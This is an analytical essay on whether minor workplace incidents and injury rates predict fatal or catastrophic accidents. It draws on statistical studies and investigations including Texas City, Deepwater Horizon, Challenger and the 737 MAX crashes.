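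The 2024 study itself is the most direct recent test. A panel of construction safety experts proposed seven factors that might set severe accidents apart, such as the lack of a work plan. They then read accounts of North American construction incidents without knowing how badly anyone had been hurt, and judged which factors were present. The incidents fell into three groups:

- serious injuries and deaths
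- potentially serious incidents, in which a worker was exposed to more than 1,500 joules of energy with no direct control in place, but escaped serious injury
- minor injuries that needed first aid at most and involved less than 500 joules

An 80-kilogram worker who falls 1.9 metres hits the ground with about 1,500 joules of energy. A direct control, such as a solid barrier or a locked-off power supply, is a safeguard that acts on the source of the energy and still works if somebody makes a mistake.

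Two of the seven factors were more common in the serious and potentially serious incidents than in the minor ones. One was a lack of direct controls, and the other was a crew that had no work plan or didn't follow it. The human factors did not differ significantly between the two groups, and no factor distinguished the serious injuries from the potentially serious incidents.

Part of this result follows from the study's definitions. An incident counts as potentially serious only if a direct control was missing, so that group was bound to score high on missing controls. The definition of a minor injury also excludes anyone who fell from a roof and was only bruised. Heinrich would have been most interested in those cases, because the same fall could have killed. The study is better evidence that low-energy injuries differ from high-energy accidents than that minor injuries in general differ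 from deaths.

The answer also depends on how broadly researchers define a cause. "Slips and falls" caused 10 percent of deaths and 25 percent of lost-time injuries in the mines, but the category covers both a miner who trips on a hose and one who falls down a shaft. If investigators separated falls on level ground from falls down shafts, much of the overlap between the causes of deaths and injuries would probably disappear.

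### The recordable injury rate

Most American companies judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means one injury a year per hundred full-time employees. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers. The rate counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses, such as a falling girder that just misses someone.

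In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) show how much of this number is chance. They assume that injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. A firm with 100 workers and a true rate of 1 will then have no injuries in 37 percent of years, one in 37 percent, and two or more in 26 percent. Its managers might get a bonus after a year with no injuries and a reprimand after a year with two or more, though the firm's safety has not changed.

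If such a firm records one injury in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. The intervals for bigger firms are narrower but still wide. Hallowell and colleagues imagine one company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The difference may be luck, because the first company's true rate could be as low as 0.69 and the second's as high as 1.19. To show that its true rate is between 0.95 and 1.05, a company with a recorded rate of 1.0 would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

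Hallowell and colleagues then analysed real records from ten construction organisations, covering monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. They fitted statistical models to past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later ones. The best model was right in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, so they concluded that the rate is 96 to 98 percent random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths, and concluded that the two "occur for different reasons".

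Many safety managers welcomed the paper. Jeremy Hakes, who manages safety at a construction company, told the trade magazine ENR that it was "tremendously validating".

One firm can be much safer than another even if a few months of injury counts don't reveal the difference, so it is easy to read too much into the figure of 96 to 98 percent. Similarly, single rolls of a loaded die are hard to predict, but the bias shows up after a few hundred rolls.

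### The 3.26 trillion hours

Hallowell and colleagues give the size of their dataset as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which cannot be right. That size made the paper's conclusions look very secure, but over 15 years it would require nearly 109 million full-time employees, or almost 11 million at each of the ten organisations. For 2021, 51 organisations reported a total of 1.02 billion hours to the Construction Industry Institute, an average of 20 million each. Ten organisations of that size would work 3 billion hours in 15 years.

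Somebody probably wrote "trillion" for "billion". The journal version, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (2021), repeats the figure, and there seems to be no published correction.

The calculations about chance don't depend on the dataset, so they still hold. A company that rewards a manager for lowering the rate from 1.6 to 1.2 in a year is usually rewarding luck.

The finding about deaths becomes much weaker if the true figure is 3.26 billion hours. According to the Construction Industry Institute's *2022 safety summary* (2022), its members had five deaths in 2021. At their death rate that year, 3.26 billion hours would include about 16 deaths. At the rate for the whole US construction industry, which was more than nine times as high, there would be about 150. Neither version of the paper gives the number of deaths or a margin of error for the association. If there were only 16 deaths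 in 1,800 monthly records, the researchers could easily have missed even a strong link with injuries.

The lack of an association also doesn't show that injuries and deaths have different causes. They could share every cause and still appear unrelated in a dataset with few deaths and a noisy injury rate. Finding out whether the causes differ requires examining the accidents.

In June 2026, Hallowell's own group published evidence that past injury rates do carry some information (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*). Safety professionals visited working sites of 31 utility and construction organisations in the United States and Canada and recorded the share of high-energy hazards that had a direct control. Organisations with lower past injury rates tended to control a larger share of these hazards, and organisations that controlled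 a larger share tended to have lower rates of serious injury and death over long periods.

This is more consistent with the mining data than with the claim that injury rates are unrelated to deaths. It supports the prediction claim only modestly, because 31 organisations is a small sample and the link to deaths is indirect. It doesn't test the prevention claim, because well-run companies may simply be better at preventing both cuts and falls from height.

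### Why the studies disagree

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, studied Finnish national figures for manufacturing and construction from 1977 to 1991. Deaths tended to be less frequent when other accidents were more frequent, and in construction this inverse relation was statistically significant. The death rate in construction also rose as the volume of building work fell.

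The Finnish and American results can both be correct, because the Finnish one covers a whole industry over time and the American one compares individual mines. Imagine ten well-run mines that each have 10 injuries and 0.05 deaths a year, and ten badly run mines that each have 40 injuries and 0.2 deaths. All twenty then hand out better gloves, which halves injuries but prevents no deaths. In a given year, the mines with more injuries will still have more deaths, even though injuries across the industry have fallen and deaths have stayed level.

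Something like this seems to have happened in American construction. *The Things That Hurt People…* reports that the rate of non-fatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off. If the fall in injuries was real, this is strong evidence against a fixed ratio between injuries and deaths.

It may not have been entirely real, because many injuries never reach the records. In *Take with a large pinch of salt*, the safety researcher Cooper cites British estimates that workers fail to report 57 to 80 percent of incidents, and that employers report only about half of the incidents they should to the regulator. Cooper also cites a 2015 British study in which a quarter of the injuries that employers had classed as less serious were major. In the United States, BCSP's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* mentions an evaluation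 of employers' records that put the possible error rate at up to 66 percent.

Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than injuries, so uneven reporting distorts the comparison. Suppose two firms each have 100 injuries a year. Workers at the first trust their managers and report 43 of the injuries, while workers at the second report 20. The second firm will look more than twice as safe, and if its managers also ignore serious hazards, it will have more deaths as well. With enough firms like these, reported injuries and deaths would appear inversely related. Saloniemi and Oksanen themselves warn that the way people produce accident statistics affects the non-fatal figures. Bonuses for low injury rates give people another reason not to report injuries.

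Hours worked are also a poor measure of exposure to lethal hazards, so a change in the mix of work can look like a change in safety. A builder that hires 500 office staff will lower its injury rate without making any scaffold safer. The Finnish result might have a similar explanation, though this is only a guess. If new building stops first in a slump and riskier repair work continues, deaths per hour will rise even if nobody has become more careless.

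A year without a death, like a year without an explosion at a chemical plant, proves little about safety. At the 2021 death rate for US construction, 9.4 per 100,000 workers, a company with 10,000 workers would have no deaths in 39 percent of years, and in 63 percent if it halved the risk. Yorio and Moore could detect modest effects because they had data on thousands of mines, including 668 years in which a mine had a death. No single company will ever have that much data.

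Cooper thinks it is still unsettled whether injury rates predict deaths. He contrasts the American mining results with a 2003 study of Australian mines, where deaths persisted while lost-time injuries declined. He suggests that companies also track a rate that counts only serious injuries, deaths and events that could have caused them. This rate would leave out the cuts and sprains that dominate the recordable rate, but include more events than a count of deaths alone. It would depend on people judging consistently which events could have killed someone, and on workers reporting the ones that hurt nobody.

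## Minor incidents and major accidents in chemicals, aviation and rail

Most of the deaths in the mining data came one at a time. Chemical releases, airliner crashes and oil-train derailments can do far more harm, and American researchers have tested whether minor incidents predict major accidents in all three industries. They found no clear link between everyday injuries and chemical accidents, a weak negative link between airline incidents and passenger deaths, and a positive link between small and large oil spills. The results are hard to compare because some sites were far more dangerous or busier than others, and because there were few major accidents.

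### Injuries and accidents at chemical plants

Since the late 1990s, American sites that store large amounts of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances have had to report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) matched these reports with the injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, collects from larger employers. The agencies shared no site identifier, so the researchers matched street addresses and company names. The matched data covered 1,086 sites from 1996 to 2000.

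At 53 of these sites, a chemical accident had killed someone, done at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors. Only about three sites had a death, so the study by Elliott and colleagues covers major accidents but hardly any catastrophes. The 53 sites had 2.62 everyday injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, 24 percent fewer than the 3.46 at the other sites. For the 95 sites where a chemical accident had injured someone, the difference was only 2 percent.

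These figures probably arise because the plants with the greatest chemical hazards tend to have few everyday injuries, not because a high injury rate is a good sign. Poultry plants had some of the highest injury rates in the data but low chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants had lower injury rates and much greater hazards.

To measure hazard, Elliott and colleagues divided the largest amount of each chemical on site by the amount at which a site has to report it, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results. A plant with eight times the reporting amount of one chemical and four times that of another scores 3 + 2 = 5. Across the 1,086 sites, the correlation between this score and the injury rate was −0.44. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, −1 that one falls as the other rises, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

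Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor, here the hazard of the plant, affects both of the things they are comparing, and it can hide a real link or even reverse it. Suppose there are 100 plants of each of these kinds:

| Kind of plant | Injuries per 100 workers a year | Chance of a major accident | Expected number of plants with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run poultry plant | 6 | 1% | 1 |
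| Badly run poultry plant | 10 | 2% | 2 |
| Well-run refinery | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Badly run refinery | 2 | 20% | 20 |

In both industries, the plants with more injuries have twice the risk of a major accident. But across all 400 plants, the 33 that have a major accident average 2.3 injuries per 100 workers, while the other 367 average 5.0. Anyone who pooled the two industries would therefore conclude that plants with more injuries are less likely to have a major accident.

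When Elliott and colleagues adjusted for the hazard score, they found no statistically significant link between a plant's injury rate and its accidents. The p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no link, was 0.14 for accidents with injuries and 0.091 for the graver group. The risk of a graver accident did not rise or fall consistently with the injury rate. Accidents with injuries did seem more common at the plants with the worst records, above 10 injuries per 100 workers a year. The same seemed true of 335 food plants and 228 chemical plants when the researchers analysed them separately, but the pattern was not statistically significant there either.

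Even that hint may be partly circular because, unlike the mine study, this one compared accidents and injuries from the same years.

Elliott and colleagues tested two hypotheses about injury records, which they labelled "sufficient" and "necessary" in an unusual use of those words. The "sufficient" hypothesis was that low injury rates go with a below-average risk of major accidents. This is close to the prediction claim, and they found no support for it. The "necessary" hypothesis was that high injury rates go with an above-average risk, and they found limited support for it. If the second hypothesis is right, a regulator could treat high injury rates as a warning, but not low rates as reassurance.

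The two hypotheses are logically linked, because if some plants are more dangerous than average, the others must be safer. But they may be only very slightly safer. If 5 percent of plants had twice the average risk, the other 95 percent would be about 5 percent safer than average.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful link. Suppose the half of the plants with more injuries were 50 percent more likely to have a grave accident. The 53 plants with grave accidents would then split about 32 to 21 between the two halves, and a standard test would miss the difference roughly three times in four. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would have needed nearly 200 plants with such accidents. About 185 of the plants eligible for OSHA's survey or already in it had one, but Elliott and colleagues could match only a third of these plants to injury records. They suggested that the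 agencies link their site numbers so that later researchers could use more of the data. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study using data from later years.

If the link is weak, managers' incentives may help explain why. Elliott and colleagues point out that a company with fewer injuries soon pays less in workers' compensation, while the savings from avoiding a chemical accident are uncertain and may take years to appear.

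### Airline incidents and passenger deaths

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, tested whether major US airlines with more non-fatal events also had more passenger deaths between January 1990 and March 1996 (Barnett 1997, *World Aviation Safety Data*). He measured death risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. This risk had a correlation of −0.10 with the rate of incidents, −0.29 with the rate of non-fatal accidents (those involving serious injury or substantial damage), and −0.34 with the rate of serious accidents alone.

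All three correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly fewer deaths. Barnett noted that leaving out minor events should have improved the indicator but made it worse. If non-fatal accidents were fatal ones that happened to end well, the serious ones should have predicted deaths best.

These correlations are very uncertain because only about ten passenger airlines were big enough to count as major. With ten airlines, a correlation must be stronger than 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. A result of −0.34 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.8 to +0.4. GRA, a consultancy that reviewed the evidence for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* (1997), warned readers not to take Barnett's result literally.

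The death risks themselves were largely luck. Barnett and Alexander Wang studied a longer period, 1987 to 1996, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). The airlines with national networks made 44.7 million flights and had 15 accidents in which passengers died. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others combined, though in the previous decade it had been about five times lower. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11 percent chance that one would do as badly as USAir. From 1997 to February 2000, USAir had no passenger deaths, while American Airlines, which had gone ten years without a passenger death on its domestic flights, had a fatal accident.

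GRA describes the same instability in a ranking of eight airlines over three overlapping decades. A different airline came first in each decade, and each of those three was in the bottom half in the other two. No indicator could correlate strongly with death rates that change this much by chance, even if it measured the airlines' real safety perfectly.

Reporting habits may also have distorted the incident figures. The FAA's *A Report On Issues Related To Public Interest In Aviation Safety Data* (1997) notes that airlines themselves report many types of incident, so a conscientious airline may look worse than a careless one, as with workplace injuries. Barnett also found that the rate of reported incidents and accidents in US domestic flying doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the death risk fell by two-thirds. Fuller reporting could account for some of the increase.

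Underreporting is a poor explanation for the negative result on serious accidents, which are much harder to hide. Chance could easily explain that result. Another possible reason is that some airlines are better at getting people out alive. If a crew evacuates a burning aircraft in time, an accident that would have been fatal becomes a non-fatal one, which raises the airline's count of serious accidents and lowers its death rate.

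Barnett and Wang accepted a version of the prevention claim, since they thought safety professionals should learn whatever they could from every incident to prevent similar events. But they rejected the prediction claim because they objected to using incident rates to measure how safe an airline currently is.

### Small and large oil spills from trains

Between 2009 and 2014, American oil production grew quickly in places with few pipelines, such as North Dakota, and producers sent much of the oil by rail. In July 2013, a train carrying North Dakota crude derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. *Analyzing the Risk of Transporting Crude Oil by Rail* (Mason, 2019) studied whether minor incidents on American oil trains, such as small leaks, predicted serious ones.

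The federal definition of a serious incident covers deaths, major injuries, evacuations of 25 or more people, closures of major transport routes and any spill of more than 119 gallons. The train at Lac-Mégantic spilled over a million gallons. Many of the serious incidents in the data may therefore have been much closer in scale to the minor ones than to a catastrophe. Over the six years, minor incidents occurred in half of all weeks and serious ones in 7 percent, or about 22 weeks.

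Mason grouped shipments by month and by the states where they began and ended, which gave 504 observations. Mason then used logistic regression, as the mine study did, to estimate how the odds of a serious incident depended on the number of minor ones in the previous three months. Each minor incident raised the odds by about 36 percent. Mason describes this as roughly a doubling for every three minor incidents, but the figures imply a factor of about 2.5. In this model, the chance of a serious incident in a given month was 1.6 percent on a route with no recent minor incidents and 4 percent on a route with three.

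This is the clearest positive result of the three studies, but the model left out the amount of traffic. A busy route will have more leaks and more derailments than a quiet one even if every train is equally safe. In Mason's other results, an extra thousand oil cars a month raised the expected number of minor incidents on a route by 26 to 38 percent.

Mason (2020), in *Oil by Rail*, asks whether more oil traffic only adds trips at the same risk or also makes each trip riskier. If the risk per trip stays the same, the number of minor incidents mostly reflects how many trains run.

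In further models, Mason adjusted for traffic and compared each route with itself at different times. These models covered serious incidents with any cargo, because serious oil incidents were so rare. Minor oil incidents were still linked to serious incidents, but mostly within the same month, when each minor incident multiplied the odds of a serious one by 2 to 2.6. In the fullest model, minor incidents two months earlier were also linked to serious incidents, but those one or three months earlier were not.

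A link between minor incidents and major accidents in the same month is little use as a warning, because the minor incidents may have come after the major accident. Railways report minor incidents themselves, and after a bad derailment they may start reporting small leaks they would otherwise have ignored.

The timing also changed when Mason grouped shipments by county instead of by state. In one county model, minor incidents three, four, eight and eleven months earlier all predicted serious ones, but the software had dropped the other eight months from the analysis. In another, only incidents seven to nine months earlier had a significant effect. If leaks were a sign of equipment about to fail, the time between minor and serious incidents should vary less from model to model. The results fit better with the idea that some routes are persistently riskier than others.

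The 2018 version of the paper had a second test, in which Mason modelled the time between serious incidents and concluded that minor ones shortened it. But the coefficients were negative, which by the paper's formula means that more minor incidents went with a lower risk of a serious one. The method may have produced this result, because Mason counted the minor incidents since the last serious one, and a longer gap leaves more time for them to accumulate. Mason dropped the test from the 2019 version, although its conclusion still mentions a shorter time between serious incidents.

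### Whether a shared hazard makes the difference

At first sight, the three results fit the idea that small events are informative about large ones when both involve the same physical hazard. A cut hand in a poultry plant does not involve the ammonia in the refrigeration system, and Elliott and colleagues learned little about chemical accidents from injuries. Some airline incidents, such as an aircraft sliding off a runway, could have ended in a crash, while others could not. On the railways, small and large spills both involve crude oil in tank cars, and the link between them was positive.

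The rail result supports this idea less than it seems to. Mason cites a newspaper investigation that blamed track problems for 59 percent of oil-train crashes. A leak from a badly closed valve involves the same cargo but has a different cause, so it is not evidence about the condition of the track. Traffic could also have produced much of the link. The other two studies had less of this problem because they used injuries per worker and events per flight.

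Aviation offers a more direct test, and there the idea failed. Few minor events resemble a major one as closely as a near midair collision does, but GRA reports that when the FAA compared near collisions with actual ones in 1990, it found no statistically significant relationship. Actual midair collisions are rare, so the study may have missed a link. The two may also tend to happen in different places. Near collisions were more common around busy airports, where controllers watch the traffic closely, but actual collisions may be more likely where nobody is directing it.

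Conversely, an airline can have many minor incidents and then a disaster of an unrelated kind. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, began flying in 1993. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* lists four incidents from the first five weeks of 1996: a hard landing in which the tail struck the ground, a nose wheel that left the runway, a skid on ice, and a flight attendant injured in turbulence. According to Aviation Week's *Table Shows DOT Data Comparing Carriers' Safety Records*, a government report dated 2 May 1996 found that ValuJet had one of the worst safety records among US airlines. On 11 May, oxygen generators started a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet DC-9, which crashed near Miami, killing everyone on board.

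None of the four incidents involved oxygen generators. But investigators blamed the crash partly on ValuJet's failure to supervise the contractor that had packed the generators, and poor supervision could also lead to worn brakes and rough landings. ValuJet was too small to be in Barnett's comparison of major airlines. It is one case, and people noticed its record because it crashed. Other airlines with many incidents never had a disaster. Still, the case shows how minor incidents could be informative about a major accident involving a different hazard, if weak management contributes to both.

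The chemical industry now collects figures that would allow a better test. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which protects individual workers from everyday injuries such as slips and cuts, from process safety, which prevents fires, explosions and toxic releases. *Process Safety Behaviours* (Prior, 2017) describes an industry standard that gives process safety its own pyramid, with large releases at the top and smaller releases below them. The next layer is events in which a safety system had to act, such as a valve shutting because a tank was too full, and the lowest layer is poor operating discipline. All the layers concern the same hazard, so this pyramid is closer to what Heinrich meant by similar accidents than a count of all injuries.

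Prior believes companies can reduce major accidents by working on the bottom of this pyramid, and cites the experience of leading chemical firms but gives no figures. In 2017 the industry had no agreed ratios between the layers. To test whether minor incidents predict major ones, researchers would need to follow many plants and check whether those with more small releases and more safety shutdowns later had more large releases, adjusting for how much dangerous material each plant handled.

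Some recent research has moved towards process safety, though it measures attitudes as well as events. In *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) note that most earlier work on safety culture focused on personal safety, even though investigators had partly blamed poor safety culture for many accidents in the oil, gas and chemical industries.

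Like the mine study, the studies by Elliott, Barnett and Mason didn't test whether preventing minor incidents prevents major accidents, and even a strong correlation in process safety data wouldn't settle the question. If a railway replaced every leaking valve, it would immediately have fewer minor incidents, but whether it would also have fewer derailments depends on what causes them.

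## What disaster investigations found

Statistical studies of catastrophes have too few cases to draw on. Investigators instead reconstruct what led to a single disaster, using emails, gauge readings and interviews that statisticians don't get to see. They can find out which smaller events came first, who knew about them and what those people did. At a refinery, a gas plant and an oil rig, managers had a good record on everyday injuries, but the disasters came from other hazards. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, engineers had already seen the fault that would cause each disaster, but the flights continued.

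### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. After a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out.

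The liquid in the tower was normally about six and a half feet deep, and the gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007), a summary of the investigation, adds that the gauge was calibrated using data sheets that probably dated from 1975. By 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. One high-level alarm had gone off early that morning, but a second, independent alarm failed.

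Liquid then spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side, and the weight of the liquid tripled the pressure at the relief valves below. The valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a 1950s vessel whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes and turned to vapour. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

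The same blowdown system had already had eight smaller but serious releases between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires. In the other six, a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near ground level and, by chance, did not ignite. One release, in February 1994, closely resembled the later disaster, because operators overfilled a neighbouring tower while a faulty gauge showed the wrong level. Someone opened an action item that year to review the blowdown system, but nobody ever completed it. The Chemical Safety Board gives inconsistent figures for how many of the eight incidents the refinery investigated, reporting none, two and three in different places.

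In the five years before the explosion, the liquid level had also risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators kept the level high because too little liquid could interrupt the flow to a furnace and damage the furnace. BP had a computer program for reporting high levels to managers, but the program had no upper limit for this tower, and nobody had switched on its reporting feature.

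Engineers knew that the drum was a poor design. In 2002 they proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. The Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. The same repair would have dealt with both the small releases and the large one, which is about as much support as one case can give the prevention claim.

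### How BP read its injury rate

Meanwhile, everyday injuries were going down. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to a visiting BP executive. A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire that March, and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers. When BP calculated its injury rate, it counted each of these three deaths as a single injury.

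After the explosion, BP paid for an outside review by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of Perrow. The panel examined how BP managed safety at its five American refineries and left the causes of the explosion to the Chemical Safety Board. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

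Preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases takes different work from preventing everyday injuries. A corroded pipe needs inspectors, maintenance money and sometimes a new design, and harnesses and seat belts don't make it any safer. Because explosions are rare, a refinery can neglect its pipes for years before its injury rate rises.

BP's vice president responsible for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City, but did not because injury rates had improved. The mistaken belief that injury rates predict catastrophic accidents therefore contributed to a decision not to step in, when doing so might have saved lives.

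British investigators had already criticised BP for drawing conclusions about major hazards from lost-time injuries, after three serious incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. The Baker Panel called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking".

Better measures existed at Texas City, although they did not all point the same way:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
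|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections of relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |
| Process safety actions closed (target: 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |

Leaks at BP's Texas City refinery rose by 52 percent in two years. The refinery's process safety manager thought fewer actions were being closed because BP had dropped that measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Senior people may not have seen the trend in leaks. In 2003, spills across BP's whole refining and marketing division fell by 11 percent while leaks at Texas City rose by 24 percent. The Department of Energy (2007), which studied the panel's findings for lessons about its own sites, identified a weakness in BP's reporting, in which figures for individual refineries were merged into totals as they passed up the company.

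Consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". A safety plan dated 15 March 2005 listed the risk that someone would be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

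The line about killing someone was not much of a prediction. Twenty-three workers had died at the site in 30 years. At that rate, if the deaths were independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months was about two in three. The safety manager's email of 20 February came much closer to predicting what happened: "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening."

Texas City shows that a plant with a low injury rate can still be unsafe. But we can't conclude from one refinery that injury rates and explosions are unrelated. The refinery's long list of deaths even fits the pattern in American mines, where researchers learned more from the severity of past injuries than from their number.

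### Longford and Deepwater Horizon

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the state of Victoria's gas for about two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped, which left a heat exchanger so cold that its steel became brittle. The exchanger broke when operators restarted the flow. Esso had an excellent record on lost-time injuries. About a month earlier, equipment at the plant had become abnormally cold in a similar way, but nobody entered this in the incident reporting system. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins published a book about the accident in 2000, five years before Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board cites him for the point that companies which concentrate on injury statistics can lose sight of worsening process safety.

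The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on 20 April 2010. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day for a management tour, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The same day, the crew tested whether the well was sealed, got abnormal pressure readings and persuaded themselves to accept them.

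A relevant near miss preceded this disaster too. Four months earlier, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had also relied on a pressure test they thought had gone well. Drilling mud then burst up onto the rig, but the crew closed the well in time. The lesson apparently never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

Managers at all three sites counted injuries and rewarded their absence, but they paid much less attention to other small events, such as a cold pipe or a cloud of vapour that drifted away. These disasters are good evidence against relying on injury counts, but they give little reason to stop learning from small events in general.

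### O-rings before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers at Thiokol and NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

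NASA had small failures to learn from, because engineers had found and documented O-rings eroded by hot gas after earlier flights. In a 1996 study of the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained what happened next as the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for any erosion. When some appeared and the shuttle still returned safely, engineers analysed it, decided that the seal had margin to spare and accepted that amount of damage as a known risk. Each step was small and documented, and engineers judged the next case of erosion against the new standard instead of the original one.

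Vaughan thought the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, so the disaster did not require anyone to be reckless. The rival explanation, the "amoral calculator", is that managers weighed lives against the schedule and chose the schedule. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that repeated delays had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe.

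The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, but this gave weak support to the managers' confidence. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with losing as many as 12 percent of flights, even assuming every launch took place in the same conditions.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The night before the launch, the engineers and managers debating whether to launch had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage. These included both cool and warm days, so no pattern stood out. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included, because all of them were above 63°F.

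NASA and its contractor recorded the relevant small failures and assigned skilled people to work on them, but still drew the wrong conclusion. This counts against a simple version of the method claim.

Normalisation also describes the start-ups at Texas City fairly well. Operators ran the tower too full without an accident, and this became the usual way to start the unit. Chemical Safety Board investigator Cheryl MacKenzie said of the refinery that "procedural workarounds were accepted as normal".

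### The two 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor showed the nose pointing too high. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable when it was made.

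Kroll, Smart and colleagues report in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that Boeing offered regulators the system's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of its safety. The version on the MAX differed in important ways, so that record was for a different system. Littlewood and Strigini's caution about relying on past successes applies here.

The first crash, which killed 189 people, followed a near miss the day before. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out which switches to use, and they landed safely. The next crew did not know how the previous crew had dealt with the fault.

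After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the procedure and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Both organizations understood much of the fault but wrongly treated it as something pilots could handle for a few months.

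Barkett and colleagues put the most weight on the weakness of outside checks. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and FAA managers overruled some of their engineers who raised concerns.

### Mechanism and frequency

A good investigation can show how a small failure grows into a large one and which repair would have stopped it. But investigators mostly go where a disaster has happened, so they can't tell how often ignored warnings end in one.

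Investigating only the refineries that exploded can't show how well ignored warnings predict explosions. Suppose that 10 refineries out of 1,000 explode, and investigators find that managers ignored warnings at all 10. If managers also ignored warnings at 90 of the other refineries, then 10 percent of the refineries with ignored warnings exploded and none of the rest did. If managers ignored warnings at all 990 others, then only 1 percent of the refineries with ignored warnings exploded, and ignored warnings don't help identify which ones will.

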